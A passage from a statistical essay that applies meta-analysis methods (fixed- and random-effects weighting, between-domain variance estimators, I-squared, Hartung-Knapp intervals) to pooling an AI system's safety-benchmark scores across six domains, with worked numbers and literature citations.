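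Rice and colleagues defend $\theta_F$ mainly on the grounds that, in many regression problems, an analyst would estimate the same quantity from the combined raw data. This makes it a natural default in their field. One of their examples combines six studies of a genetic variant and blood pressure, where the precision-weighted slope matches the slope from a single regression that adjusts for study. The argument doesn't carry over to plain proportions. Combining all of system X's responses gives the item-pooled rate, 89.1%, because the raw data supply only the first of the two factors in the weights.

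Domínguez Islas and Rice (2018), in *Addressing the estimation of standard errors in fixed effects meta-analysis*, offer a different defence. They write that the research goal should ideally determine what to estimate, but when the goal is only "some average of the effects", they suggest choosing the average that can be estimated most precisely, which they prove is $\theta_F$. I find this unconvincing for safety scores. The domains that are easiest to measure precisely are the ones where failures are rare, so the most precise average gives more weight to the system's best results.

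The plural model doesn't require that choice. Lin and colleagues point out that an analyst who regards all the studies as equally important should estimate the unweighted average of the true effects instead. They re-analyse two studies of a genetic variant and prostate cancer, with odds ratios of 0.29 and 0.93. The precision-weighted result is 0.77 and the unweighted one is 0.52, and both intervals exclude 1. Both results use the same model but have different estimands.

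Lin and colleagues also derive weights that estimate the unweighted average with the smallest mean squared error, accepting a little bias in exchange for lower variance. Their estimate always falls between the unweighted and precision-weighted averages. For system X, it is 80.1% when the observed scores are used in place of the true ones. The domains differ so much that more than a slight shift toward the precision-weighted average would add more error through bias than it removed by lowering variance.

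Inverse-variance weights seem a good choice for one task, testing whether two systems differ at all. The evaluator takes the difference between the systems in each domain and averages those differences using inverse-variance weights. The hypothesis being tested, which Rice and colleagues call the *strong null*, is that the systems are equally safe in every domain. Under this hypothesis all the true differences are zero, so the common-effect assumption holds exactly. Rice and colleagues note that the test has good power compared with a wide range of rival tests. A significant result means that the systems differ in at least one domain, but it doesn't show which is safer overall. The test can also miss gains in one domain that are cancelled out by losses in another.

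### Estimated weights and a misleading interval

Even on the plural reading, the interval of 94.4% to 96.3% is too narrow, because the standard formula treats each $v_i$ as known when the evaluator has to estimate it. Domínguez Islas and Rice show that this error matters whenever the true effects differ, even in large samples. Putting slightly too much weight on one of two domains does no harm if their true scores are the same, but it moves the average if those scores are 98% and 40%. Larger tests shrink the errors in the weights and the scores at the same rate, so the interval stays too narrow by about the same factor.

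For proportions the problem is worse, because the score and its estimated variance come from the same count and move together. Suppose 7 of system X's 500 misinformation responses had been unsafe instead of 10, a difference of about one standard error. The misinformation score would rise from 98% to 98.6%. The pooled estimate would rise by a full point, to 96.3%, because misinformation's share of the weight would also grow, from 63% to 71%. With fixed weights, the pooled estimate would rise by only 0.4 points. A first-order approximation that lets the weights change with the scores in all six domains gives a standard error of about 0.94 points instead of 0.50.

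### The prompt budget and the estimand

Under the plural reading, a larger sample in one domain changes the quantity being estimated, whereas with most statistical methods it only improves the estimate. In the earlier example, the 900 extra privacy prompts leave every domain score unchanged but raise privacy's share of the weight from 1% to 9%, which lowers the fixed-effect estimate from 95.3% to 90.6%.

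Researchers doing a systematic review are supposed to define their question before they collect data, but the variances that define $\theta_F$ become known only after the studies are collected. Stevens (2026) raises this objection in *The applicability to systematic reviews of common effect, random effects and fixed effects approaches* and compares the problem to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires first and then paints the target around the bullet hole. The common-effect and random-effects methods avoid the problem because their variances affect the estimate without defining the quantity being estimated.

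One of his examples combines two trials of a drug for fatigue in cancer patients. The first recruited patients who were not having chemotherapy, and the second recruited patients who were. The trials' weights are 43% and 57% for fatigue scores, but 16% and 84% for side effects. Under the plural reading, the pooled estimates therefore describe the drug's benefit in one mixture of patients and its harms in another.

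Comparing AI systems raises the same difficulty. In the earlier retraining example, privacy improved to 60% and misinformation slipped to 93%. The fixed-effect estimate falls from 95.3% to 91.9%, although the equal-weight mean rises. Misinformation's share of the weight also falls, from 63% to 34%, because a score of 93% has a larger sampling variance than a score of 98%. With the original weights, the retrained system would have scored 92.4%, so about half a point of the fall comes from the change in weights, even though both versions answered the same prompts. An evaluator comparing systems this way should at least use the same weights for all of them.

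Stevens also ran simulations in which true effects varied around zero. With 35 studies and the largest variation he tried, only 53% of the 95% fixed-effects intervals contained zero. He notes that this isn't a fault in the intervals, which are meant to cover $\theta_F$, not the centre of the distribution. But a reader who took them as intervals for the centre could be badly misled.

Stevens makes an exception for some multicentre trials, in which the investigators choose the centres and their sizes. If they choose the sizes to reflect how much each group of patients matters, he accepts that $\theta_F$ is well defined and defensible as a target. This exception might seem to cover an evaluator who sets the number of prompts per domain in advance, since the evaluator could argue that the prompt budget expresses priorities.

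I think this only partly works. The evaluator controls the number of prompts, but the weight also depends on $p(1-p)$, which the system's behaviour determines. To give privacy the same weight as misinformation in system X's test, the evaluator would need about 6,100 privacy prompts against 500 for misinformation, and could only work that out after seeing the scores. Many prompt budgets also reflect cost or convenience more than priorities. Rice and colleagues say that $\theta_F$ is less useful when sample sizes vary so much that the combined population resembles no plausible real one. Their example is magnesium treatment after heart attacks, where several small trials found a benefit and two very large ones, one with 58,050 patients, found none. Whether to let the large trials dominate is a judgement about which patients matter, which can't be derived from the variances.

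### Errors that domains share

Everything so far assumes that an error in one domain is unrelated to errors in the others. A shared judge breaks this assumption, and so do prompts in different domains that come from the same templates. The evaluator then needs the *covariance matrix* $V$, a square table with the variances $v_i$ on the diagonal and, in every other cell, the covariance between the errors in two domains. Domínguez Islas and Rice prove that the weights with the smallest variance are

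$$a = \frac{V^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}^{T}V^{-1}\mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The variance of the resulting average is $1/(\mathbf{1}^{T}V^{-1}\mathbf{1})$. If the errors are independent, every off-diagonal cell is zero, $V^{-1}\mathbf{1}$ is just the list of values $1/v_i$, and the ordinary weights come back.

In the simplest case of dependence, the judge shifts every domain score by the same unknown amount. If that shift has variance $s^2$, the best weights stay the same, but the variance of the estimate grows by $s^2$. A shift with a standard deviation of 2 points would raise system X's standard error from 0.50 to 2.06, and adding prompts or domains can't bring it below 2.

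A real judge is unlikely to shift all scores equally. For two domains whose errors have covariance $c$, the weight on the first is

$$a_1 = \frac{v_2 - c}{v_1 + v_2 - 2c}$$

In the earlier example, the judge mistakes one unsafe response in five for a safe one, and the corrected scores are 81.25% for self-harm and 25% for privacy. If the evaluator estimated the judge's error rate from 50 hand-checked unsafe responses, the estimate has a standard error of 5.7 points. Each point of error in that estimate moves both corrected scores in the same direction, self-harm by 0.23 points and privacy by 0.94 points. Including sampling error, the variances of the corrected scores are 11.7 for self-harm and 65.6 for privacy, and their covariance is 7.0.

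Accounting for the covariance raises self-harm's share of the weight from 84.8% to 92.6% and the pooled score from 72.7% to 77.1%. The standard error also rises, from 3.2 to 3.4 points, because the two scores contain some of the same information.

Suppose the evaluator hand-checked only 20 unsafe responses. The variances rise to 14.4 for self-harm and 107.8 for privacy, and the covariance rises to 17.6, which is larger than the self-harm variance. The formula then gives self-harm a weight of 103.7% and privacy a weight of −3.7%, so the pooled score is 83.3%, higher than either domain's score. With two domains, one weight is negative whenever the covariance exceeds the smaller variance.

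A negative weight makes sense only under the common-effect assumption. If both domains truly had the same score, a much lower privacy result would suggest that the evaluator had overestimated the judge's error rate and so corrected both scores too far down. It would then be reasonable to raise the self-harm score a little. But if system X really is worse at privacy, the negative weight means that a better privacy score would lower its overall safety score, which a summary of safety should not do.

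In *Causal Inference and Evidence Synthesis for Semi-continuous Exposures with Multiple Outcomes*, Wang, Cook and colleagues use the full covariance matrix to combine effects on several outcomes, but only after testing whether the effects are similar. They study executive function, mathematics, and learning and memory scores in children whose mothers drank alcohol during pregnancy. The scores are correlated because each child has all three. In the Detroit group, the estimated effects of a higher dose were −0.73, −0.24 and −0.40, with little evidence of a difference between them ($p = 0.62$). This only weakly supports a common effect, because the intervals were wide and the largest estimate was three times the smallest. For System X's domains, the same test would reject a common effect.

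An evaluator who still wants a pooled score can more simply keep the ordinary inverse-variance weights, which are never negative, and use the covariance matrix only to compute the standard error, as $\sqrt{a^{T}Va}$. In the example with 20 hand-checked responses, this gives a standard error of 4.0 points, compared with 3.8 for the weights that include a negative value.

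## Estimating the variance between domains

Sampling error makes the observed domain scores more spread out than the true scores. To correct for this, an evaluator works out how much spread sampling error alone would produce and attributes the rest to *heterogeneity*, meaning real differences between the domains. The *between-domain variance*, $\tau^2$, measures heterogeneity as the variance of the true domain scores. Its square root, $\tau$, is in percentage points.

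### Cochran's Q

The usual measure of total scatter is Cochran's $Q$. Take each domain's deviation from the fixed-effect estimate $\hat\mu$, square it, divide by the domain's sampling variance, and add up the results:

$$Q = \sum w_i (y_i - \hat\mu)^2, \qquad w_i = 1/v_i$$

For system X, $\hat\mu$ is 95.3%.

| Domain | Deviation (points) | Contribution to $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | +2.7 | 18.0 |
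| Malicious use | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Hate speech | −3.3 | 4.5 |
| Self-harm | −10.3 | 16.8 |
| Professional advice | −25.3 | 30.6 |
| Privacy | −55.3 | 127.6 |
| Total | | 197.6 |

To judge whether 197.6 is large, we need the value that sampling error alone would give. Suppose all $k$ domains share one true score $\mu$. The squared deviation of $y_i$ from $\mu$ is then $v_i$ on average, so $w_i(y_i-\mu)^2$ averages 1, and the sum over all domains averages $k$. But $Q$ uses deviations from the estimate $\hat\mu$, which lies closer to the scores than $\mu$ does because it comes from those same scores. The two sums are related by

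$$\sum w_i(y_i-\mu)^2 = Q + (\hat\mu-\mu)^2\sum w_i$$

The variance of $\hat\mu$ is $1/\sum w_i$, so the last term averages 1, which leaves $k-1$ for $Q$.

Under the common-effect assumption, $Q$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. With six domains, its expected value is 5, and it would exceed 11.07 in only 5% of tests. System X's $Q$ is 197.6, far larger than sampling error could plausibly produce.

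### The DerSimonian-Laird estimate

If the true scores vary with variance $\tau^2$, each score has a total variance of $v_i+\tau^2$ around the overall mean. Repeating the calculation with this larger variance, the sum on the left averages $k+\tau^2\sum w_i$, and the term for $\hat\mu$ averages $1+\tau^2\sum w_i^2/\sum w_i$. Subtracting gives

$$E(Q) = (k-1) + \tau^2\left(\sum w_i - \frac{\sum w_i^2}{\sum w_i}\right)$$

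DerSimonian and Laird put the observed $Q$ in place of its expected value and solved for $\tau^2$:

$$\hat\tau^2_{DL} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{Q-(k-1)}{\sum w_i - \sum w_i^2/\sum w_i}\right\}$$

For system X, the numerator is $197.6 - 5 = 192.6$. The weights add up to 4.047, and $\sum w_i^2/\sum w_i$ is 1.831, so the denominator is 2.215. The estimate of $\tau^2$ is 87 squared percentage points, or 0.0087 if the scores are fractions, so $\tau$ is 9.3 points.

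The formula gives a negative number whenever $Q$ is below $k-1$. With six domains that share one true score, this happens in about 58% of tests. A variance can't be negative, so the evaluator reports zero. This biases the estimate upward, as Veroniki, Jackson and colleagues (2015) point out in *Methods to estimate the between‐study variance and its uncertainty in meta‐analysis*. The untruncated formula would be right on average if the sampling variances were known, and replacing its negative results with zeros raises that average.

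### A second estimate, more than twice as large

The Hedges estimate is simpler. It uses the ordinary variance of the domain scores around their plain average $\bar y$, which is expected to equal $\tau^2$ plus the mean sampling variance. So subtract the mean sampling variance:

$$\hat\tau^2_{H} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{k-1}\sum (y_i-\bar y)^2 - \frac{1}{k}\sum v_i\right\}$$

System X's six scores have a variance of 483.6 squared points, and their mean sampling variance is 9.2. The estimate of $\tau^2$ is the difference, 474.4, or 0.0474 on the fraction scale, which makes $\tau$ 21.8 points.

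Both methods estimate $\tau^2$, but their estimates differ by a factor of more than five. We can see why by writing each estimate as an average over pairs of domains, since the variance of a set of scores is half the average squared difference between pairs. The Hedges estimate weights all 15 pairs equally, while the DerSimonian-Laird estimate weights each pair in proportion to $w_i w_j$, the product of the two domains' precisions.

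The pair of misinformation and malicious use, whose scores differ by only 3 points, has 48% of the weight. Those two domains and hate speech all score between 92% and 98%, and the three pairs among them have 79% of the weight. The five pairs that include privacy have less than 4%, compared with a third in the Hedges estimate. So the DerSimonian-Laird estimate mostly reflects how much the high-scoring domains differ from one another.

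This would do no harm if precision were unrelated to the scores, because scores in the precisely measured domains would then vary about as much as in the rest. Veroniki and colleagues list correlation between the estimates and their sampling variances as a possible source of bias in the DerSimonian-Laird method. Some correlation is almost unavoidable for safety scores, because higher scores usually have smaller variances.

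The DerSimonian-Laird and Hedges methods nearly agree on the logit scale, where the variances are much more alike. They give a $\tau$ of 1.43 and 1.52, respectively. The mean logit of 1.91 corresponds to a score of 87%, and logits one $\tau$ (1.52) below and above it correspond to scores of about 60% and 97%.

For system X on the percentage scale, a $\tau$ of 22 points is more believable than 9, because the observed scores have a standard deviation of 22.0 points and sampling error accounts for only about 2% of their variance.

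### Paule-Mandel and REML

Two other methods update the weights as they go. The Paule-Mandel method starts from the fact that, if we knew $\tau^2$, the right weights would be $1/(v_i+\tau^2)$, and a version of $Q$ with those weights would again have an expected value of $k-1$:

$$Q(\tau^2) = \sum \frac{(y_i-\hat\mu(\tau^2))^2}{v_i+\tau^2}$$

Here $\hat\mu(\tau^2)$ is the average of the scores with the same weights. The evaluator tries a value of $\tau^2$, computes the weights, the average and $Q(\tau^2)$, and compares $Q(\tau^2)$ with $k-1$. If $Q(\tau^2)$ is higher than $k-1$, the trial value is too small. Because $Q(\tau^2)$ falls as $\tau^2$ rises, at most one value of $\tau^2$ makes it equal to $k-1$. If $Q(\tau^2)$ is already below $k-1$ at $\tau^2=0$, the estimate is zero.

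For system X, $Q(\tau^2)$ falls from 197.6 at zero to 23.3 at the DerSimonian-Laird value of 87, and reaches 5 at 467, which makes $\tau$ 21.6 points. An evaluator can avoid the search by putting the DerSimonian-Laird estimate into the weights and solving the corresponding moment equation once. This *two-step* estimate is 436, much closer to 467 than the DerSimonian-Laird value is.

*Restricted maximum likelihood*, or REML, assumes that the true scores follow a normal distribution. Each observed score then comes from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $v_i+\tau^2$. Ordinary maximum likelihood looks for the pair of values that makes the observed scores most probable. It tends to give too small a $\tau^2$, because it measures scatter around a mean fitted to the same scores and makes no allowance for the fitting. REML adds a correction for this. With $a_i = 1/(v_i+\hat\tau^2)$,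 its estimate satisfies

$$\hat\tau^2 = \frac{\sum a_i^2\left[(y_i-\hat\mu)^2 - v_i\right]}{\sum a_i^2} + \frac{1}{\sum a_i}$$

or is zero if the right-hand side is negative. The first term takes each squared deviation, subtracts the part due to sampling error, and averages the remainders. The second term is the correction. Since $\hat\tau^2$ also appears inside $a_i$, the evaluator starts with a guess, computes the right-hand side, and feeds the answer back in. Starting from 87, the successive values for system X are 346, 436 and 454, and they settle at 458.

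| Method | $\tau^2$ (squared points) | $\tau$ (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DerSimonian-Laird | 87 | 9.3 |
| Maximum likelihood | 378 | 19.4 |
| Two-step DerSimonian-Laird | 436 | 20.9 |
| REML | 458 | 21.4 |
| Paule-Mandel | 467 | 21.6 |
| Hedges | 474 | 21.8 |

The updated methods land near the Hedges figure because, once $\tau^2$ is much larger than every $v_i$, the weights $1/(v_i+\tau^2)$ are almost equal.

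Real data sets show smaller gaps. Veroniki and colleagues applied the methods to 11 lung cancer trials with results on a logarithmic scale, and got estimates of 0.132 from DerSimonian-Laird, 0.156 from REML, 0.190 from Paule-Mandel and 0.224 from Hedges. The order of the estimates varies between data sets. For 18 cervical cancer trials that differed less, the Hedges estimate was zero and the REML estimate was 0.020. The documentation for metafor, a widely used R package for meta-analysis, has an example in which the Hedges estimate is zero while six other methods give between 0.010 and 0.025. An analyst using only the Hedges method in that example would conclude that there was no variance between the studies.

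### Simulation comparisons

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true $\tau^2$ and can check which method comes closest to it. Veroniki and colleagues reviewed the published comparisons of 16 estimators and tentatively recommended Paule-Mandel, with REML as another good choice for continuous outcomes such as blood pressure. They were cautious because researchers had tested many of the methods under different conditions and never against each other.

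Langan, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *A comparison of heterogeneity variance estimators in simulated random-effects meta-analyses*, had a further reason for caution, because eight of 12 earlier simulation studies recommended methods that their own authors had invented. Langan and colleagues proposed no new method and compared nine existing ones in 5,440 scenarios, simulating 5,000 meta-analyses in each. The number of studies ranged from 2 to 100, and the average share of variation due to real differences ranged from 0% to 95%. The outcomes were either standardised differences between two groups' means or odds ratios.

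DerSimonian-Laird estimates were too low when the studies were small and heterogeneity was high, especially for odds ratios. Paule-Mandel was often roughly unbiased in those conditions. But when half the studies had 40 participants and the rest had between 2,000 and 4,000, Paule-Mandel and Hedges estimates were considerably too high, and DerSimonian-Laird was among the better methods. The earlier simulations that favoured Paule-Mandel had not included such large differences in study size. Langan and colleagues recommended REML, or the two-step DerSimonian-Laird estimate for anyone who wants a non-iterative method. When events were rare, every method's estimates were far too low unless the studies were large.

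The estimate of 22 points seems unlikely to be too high, even though system X's sampling variances differ by a factor of 61, which resembles the mixture of small and large studies. Privacy, the noisiest domain, is 40 points below the plain average with a standard error of 4.9, and no reasonable allowance for noise would remove that gap. Langan and colleagues also drew each study's true effect independently of the study's size, whereas system X scores best in its largest domains.

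Neither outcome in these simulations is a single proportion like a domain score. Bakbergenuly, Hoaglin and Kulinskaya (2019), in *Estimation in meta‐analyses of mean difference and standardized mean difference*, found that the estimators' performance varies widely across types of effect measure, so the rankings may not hold for domain scores. A reasonable precaution is to compute $\tau$ by at least two methods. A large gap between the estimates, as with system X, suggests that precision and score are related.

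### I squared and its misreadings

Many reports give $I^2$ in place of $\tau$. It estimates the share of the observed variation between scores that isn't sampling error:

$$I^2 = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{Q-(k-1)}{Q}\right\}$$

For system X, $I^2$ is $192.6/197.6$, or 97.5%. $I^2$ compares the real differences between domains with the sampling error, so it can be high because the differences are large or because the measurements are precise.

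Suppose another system has true domain scores around 85% with a $\tau$ of 5 points, and an evaluator tests it in six domains of equal size. If we treat the sampling variance as the same in every domain, the results depend on the number of prompts as follows.

| Prompts per domain | Sampling variance | Real share of variance | Chance that $Q$ is significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25.5 | 50% | 35% |
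| 100 | 12.8 | 66% | 59% |
| 400 | 3.2 | 89% | 94% |
| 1,600 | 0.8 | 97% | over 99% |

The third column is $\tau^2/(\tau^2+v)$, the quantity that $I^2$ estimates. It rises from 50% to 97% although the system and the differences between its domains stay the same. With 10,000 prompts per domain, a $\tau$ of just 1 point would give 89%.

Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008), in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*, showed this using 70 trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks. They kept the DerSimonian-Laird estimate of $\tau^2$ from the real trials and simulated new trials with greater precision. $I^2$ was 18.6% at the original precision, 29.2% at four times that precision, 84.8% at 16 times and 96.0% at 64 times. The corresponding estimates of $\tau^2$ were 0.018, 0.008, 0.027 and 0.028, and they attribute the differences to random variation. In 99 published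 meta-analyses with some estimated heterogeneity, they also found that $I^2$ was higher where the studies were larger, even after adjusting for $\tau$.

System X is an example in the other direction. Its typical sampling variance, as implied by the $I^2$ formula, is 2.3 squared points. With that variance, replacing the DerSimonian-Laird estimate with the Hedges estimate raises $I^2$ only from 97.5% to 99.5%, even though $\tau$ rises from 9 points to 22.

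Borenstein, Higgins and colleagues (2017), in *Basics of meta-analysis*, describe a treatment with a mean effect of 50 points and an $I^2$ of 50%. That $I^2$ is consistent with effects that range from 40 to 60 across populations or from 10 to 90, so they recommend reporting the range itself.

Fixed thresholds for $I^2$ have the same weakness. The 2008 edition of the Cochrane Handbook, a guide for medical reviewers, gave overlapping bands, from 0% to 40% ("might not be important") up to 75% to 100% ("considerable heterogeneity"), and warned that thresholds can mislead. Rücker and colleagues found that some reviewers still refused to pool studies when $I^2$ exceeded 50%. They suggest deciding beforehand how large a $\tau$ would matter in practice. An evaluator might decide, for example, that a $\tau$ above 5 points makes a single overall score uninformative.

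$I^2$ is also unreliable when there are few domains. von Hippel (2015) calculated in *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses* that seven studies with no real differences give an average $I^2$ of 12%, because negative values are set to zero, which raises the average. The average is 11% for ten studies and 6% for 50. The same calculation for six domains gives 13%.

### How well six domains can determine tau

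The sample size for estimating $\tau$ is the number of domains. Adding prompts makes each score more precise, but $\tau$ is still estimated from only six scores.

The *Q-profile* method gives an interval for $\tau^2$ using the same function as Paule-Mandel. If the true scores are normally distributed and the sampling variances are known, $Q(\tau^2)$ at the correct $\tau^2$ follows a chi-square distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. With 5 degrees of freedom, the middle 95% of that distribution lies between 0.83 and 12.83. The interval contains every $\tau^2$ for which $Q(\tau^2)$ is in that range. For system X, it runs from 171 to 2,892 squared points, so the 95% interval for $\tau$ is 13.1 to 53.8 points.

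The upper end is impossible, because scores between 0 and 100% can't have a standard deviation above 50 points, a limit the normal distribution doesn't have. The DerSimonian-Laird estimate of 9.3 points is outside the interval. Veroniki and colleagues warn that this can happen and advise pairing the Q-profile interval with the Paule-Mandel estimate to avoid it.

Even this wide interval may be too narrow. Van Aert, Van Assen and Viechtbauer (2019), in *Statistical properties of methods based on the Q-statistic*, found that such intervals contain the true value less often than they should, especially when the studies are small. This happens because the methods assume that sampling error is normal and that its variance is known, and real data violate both assumptions. Both are poor approximations for a small domain with a score near 100%.

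More prompts would do very little to narrow the 95% interval for $\tau$. If an evaluator had unlimited prompts in every domain, the scores would have no sampling error, and the interval around an estimate of 10 points would depend only on the number of domains.

| Domains | 95% interval for $\tau$ when the estimate is 10 points |
|---|---|
| 5 | 6.0 to 28.7 |
| 6 | 6.2 to 24.5 |
| 10 | 6.9 to 18.3 |
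| 20 | 7.6 to 14.6 |
| 30 | 8.0 to 13.4 |

With five domains, the upper end of the range for $\tau$ is almost five times the lower end. Langan and colleagues also found every estimator imprecise with fewer than ten studies, and they advise against relying on any single estimate to gauge heterogeneity in most meta-analyses. A Bayesian prior on $\tau$ can narrow the range, but with so few domains the prior strongly affects the estimate.

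The estimate can also depend heavily on a single domain. Without privacy, the Hedges estimate for system X falls from 21.8 points to 10.9. Which figure better describes the system depends on whether untested domains would resemble privacy, and six scores are too few to tell. Despite this uncertainty, most analysts treat the estimate of $\tau^2$ as exact. *A Re-Analysis of the Cochrane Library Data* reports that random-effects models almost always incorporate only the point estimate.

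### When Q is not significant

The domains clearly differ for system X. A test where $Q$ is below the 5% threshold is a harder case, because an evaluator may treat the result as enough reason to assume that all domains share one true score.

In the earlier example with a $\tau$ of 5 points and 50 prompts per domain, $Q$ is significant only 35% of the time, even though a typical pair of true scores would differ by several points. Von Hippel notes that the test has even less power when one study is much larger than the others, which is common in collections of safety benchmarks. With enough data, however, $Q$ will be significant even for differences too small to matter. For example, it detects a $\tau$ of 1 point 94% of the time with 10,000 prompts per domain.

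Suppose one of those evaluators with 50 prompts per domain gets a $Q$ of 8. The p-value is 0.16, and $I^2$ is 37.5%, inside the Handbook's "might not be important" band. The estimate of $\tau$ is 3.9 points, but its Q-profile interval runs from 0 to 14.8 points. The data are therefore compatible both with no differences between domains and with differences that any user would care about.

$I^2$ can be zero even when the true effects differ. *Meta-analysis of randomized phase II trials to inform subsequent phase III decisions* describes a set of early-stage trials with an $I^2$ of 0% that were so small and imprecise that sampling error would have hidden real differences of almost any size. Many researchers would still conclude from the 0% that a fixed-effect model is appropriate. The paper recommends choosing between the two models before seeing the data. For safety domains that choice is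 usually easy, because evaluators already expect the domains to differ, and a non-significant $Q$ from a few hundred prompts is weak evidence against that expectation.

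## The random-effects estimate and its intervals

Once an evaluator has an estimate of $\tau^2$, the weights can allow for real differences between domains. The random-effects model has two levels. Each domain has its own true score $\theta_i$, and the true scores vary around a mean $\mu$ with variance $\tau^2$. Each observed score $y_i$ then varies around its own $\theta_i$ with sampling variance $v_i$:

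$$\theta_i \sim N(\mu, \tau^2), \qquad y_i \sim N(\theta_i, v_i)$$

An observed score can therefore miss $\mu$ for two reasons:

$$y_i - \mu = (\theta_i - \mu) + (y_i - \theta_i)$$

The domain may really be easier or harder than average, which contributes a variance of $\tau^2$, and the test may have drawn lucky or unlucky prompts, which contributes $v_i$. If the two parts are independent, their variances add up to $v_i + \tau^2$. Inverse-variance weights still give the most precise average, but now they use the total variance:

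$$w_i^* = \frac{1}{v_i + \tau^2}, \qquad \hat\mu_{RE} = \frac{\sum w_i^* y_i}{\sum w_i^*}, \qquad SE = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum w_i^*}}$$

If $\tau^2$ is zero, this is the fixed-effect estimate. Random-effects pooling adds $\tau^2$ to every domain's variance, so as $\tau^2$ grows, the differences between the $v_i$ matter less and the weights move towards equality. Misinformation has 61 times the weight of privacy when $\tau$ is zero, 3.5 times when $\tau$ is 3 points, and 1.3 times at the DerSimonian-Laird value of 9.3 points.

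| Domain | Fixed-effect weight | Weight with $\tau^2 = 87$ (DerSimonian-Laird) | Weight with $\tau^2 = 474$ (Hedges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 63.0% | 18.2% | 17.0% |
| Malicious use | 20.8% | 18.0% | 16.9% |
| Hate speech | 10.1% | 17.8% | 16.9% |
| Self-harm | 3.9% | 17.0% | 16.8% |
| Professional advice | 1.2% | 14.7% | 16.3% |
| Privacy | 1.0% | 14.3% | 16.2% |
| Pooled estimate | 95.3% | 81.8% | 80.4% |

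The two values of $\tau^2$ differ by a factor of more than five, but the pooled estimates differ by only 1.4 points. The choice of $\tau^2$ has a much larger effect on the uncertainty.

### The interval for the mean

With the DerSimonian-Laird $\tau^2$, the standard error is 4.0 points and the normal 95% interval is 74.0% to 89.6%. With the Hedges $\tau^2$, the standard error is 9.0 points and the interval is 62.8% to 98.0%.

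The equal-weight mean of the same scores is 80.0%, close to the random-effects estimate of 80.4%, but its standard error is only 1.24 points, a seventh as large. The standard errors differ because the two methods estimate different quantities. The equal-weight mean describes the six domains in the test, so only the sampling of prompts makes it uncertain. The random-effects estimate is for the mean of a wider population of domains, and another six domains from that population could have a quite different average. More prompts would hardly reduce its standard error, which can't fall below $\tau/\sqrt{6}$ even with unlimited prompts. That limit is 8.9 points for the Hedges value of $\tau$.

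The normal interval also treats the estimate of $\tau^2$ as exact. Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015), in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*, describe the usual remedy, which two pairs of statisticians proposed independently. The *Hartung-Knapp interval* keeps the pooled estimate and changes the width. The evaluator first computes

$$q = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum w_i^*(y_i - \hat\mu_{RE})^2$$

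and then the interval

$$\hat\mu_{RE} \pm t_{k-1}\,\sqrt{q}\;SE$$

Here $t_{k-1}$, which replaces 1.96, is the 97.5% point of the Student $t$ distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. For six domains it is 2.57. The factor $q$ measures the scatter of the scores relative to the scatter implied by the estimated $\tau^2$, so it should be near 1 if that estimate is about right. With the Paule-Mandel estimate, $q$ is exactly 1 unless the estimate is zero.

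For system X with the DerSimonian-Laird $\tau^2$, $q$ is 4.66 because the scores scatter much more than expected if $\tau$ were 9.3 points. The standard error rises from 4.0 to 8.6 points, and the interval becomes 59.7% to 103.9%. With the Hedges value, $q$ is 0.98 and the interval is 57.5% to 103.3%. The Hartung-Knapp interval is nearly the same for both values of $\tau^2$, whereas the normal interval is more than twice as wide with the Hedges value. This stability is a strong reason to prefer the Hartung-Knapp interval when the estimators disagree.

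Both Hartung-Knapp intervals extend above 100%, the maximum possible score, because the model assumes a normal distribution on the percentage scale, and a normal distribution has no upper limit. Pooling on the logit scale avoids this problem. On that scale, the DerSimonian-Laird $\tau$ is 1.43 and the pooled logit is 1.90, which converts back to an estimate of 87.0%, with a Hartung-Knapp interval of 57.2% to 97.1%.

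The 87.0% and the 81.8% estimate different quantities, however. The 87.0% is a converted mean logit, which under the model gives the *median* of the true scores. Their distribution on the percentage scale has a long lower tail, so the mean is lower, at about 80%. An evaluator who reports a converted logit should say whether it is a median or a mean.

### How often the intervals contain the mean

IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014) compared the normal and Hartung-Knapp intervals by simulation in *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward*. They simulated many scenarios, each with 10,000 meta-analyses of treatments with no average effect, and counted how often each method found a significant effect. An accurate method should find one 5% of the time. The table gives the highest error rates they found for continuous outcomes when the true effects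 varied.

| Trials | Normal, equal sizes | Hartung-Knapp, equal sizes | Normal, one trial ten times larger | Hartung-Knapp, one trial ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 5.4% | 30.9% | 9.2% |
| 5 | 12.7% | 5.5% | 14.5% | 9.9% |
| 10 | 8.8% | 5.6% | 10% | 8.8% |
| 20 | 6.6% | 5.3% | 7.8% | 7.2% |

The false-positive rates with Hartung-Knapp stay near 5% when the trials are equally large and can almost double when one trial is much larger than the rest. IntHout and colleagues also applied both methods to 689 real meta-analyses from the Cochrane Database. With the normal interval, 315 were significant, and 79 of those were no longer significant with Hartung-Knapp. In meta-analyses of a few trials of unequal size, the switch removed about half of the significant results. Nobody knows which of those results were false, so the comparison measures only how often the choice of method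 changes whether a result is significant.

The Hartung-Knapp interval can also be too short. If a few scores happen to lie close together, $q$ can be almost zero, which makes the interval very narrow. Röver and colleagues give an example with three studies of a genetic variant and childhood arthritis. They estimated $\tau^2$ with three methods and got zero each time, and $q$ was 0.31. But a 95% interval for $\tau^2$ included a value corresponding to an $I^2$ of 90%, so the studies could easily have agreed by chance.

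The *modified* Hartung-Knapp interval never lets $q$ go below 1:

$$q^\star = \max\{1, q\}$$

In the arthritis example, the normal interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, the Hartung-Knapp interval 2.40, and the modified interval 4.30. Only the modified interval includes no association. In simulations with 2 to 11 studies, Röver and colleagues found that the modified interval's error rate stayed close to or below 5% even when the studies were very unequal. The interval was often much too wide, especially with two studies. They recommend it when there are few studies and their precision varies.

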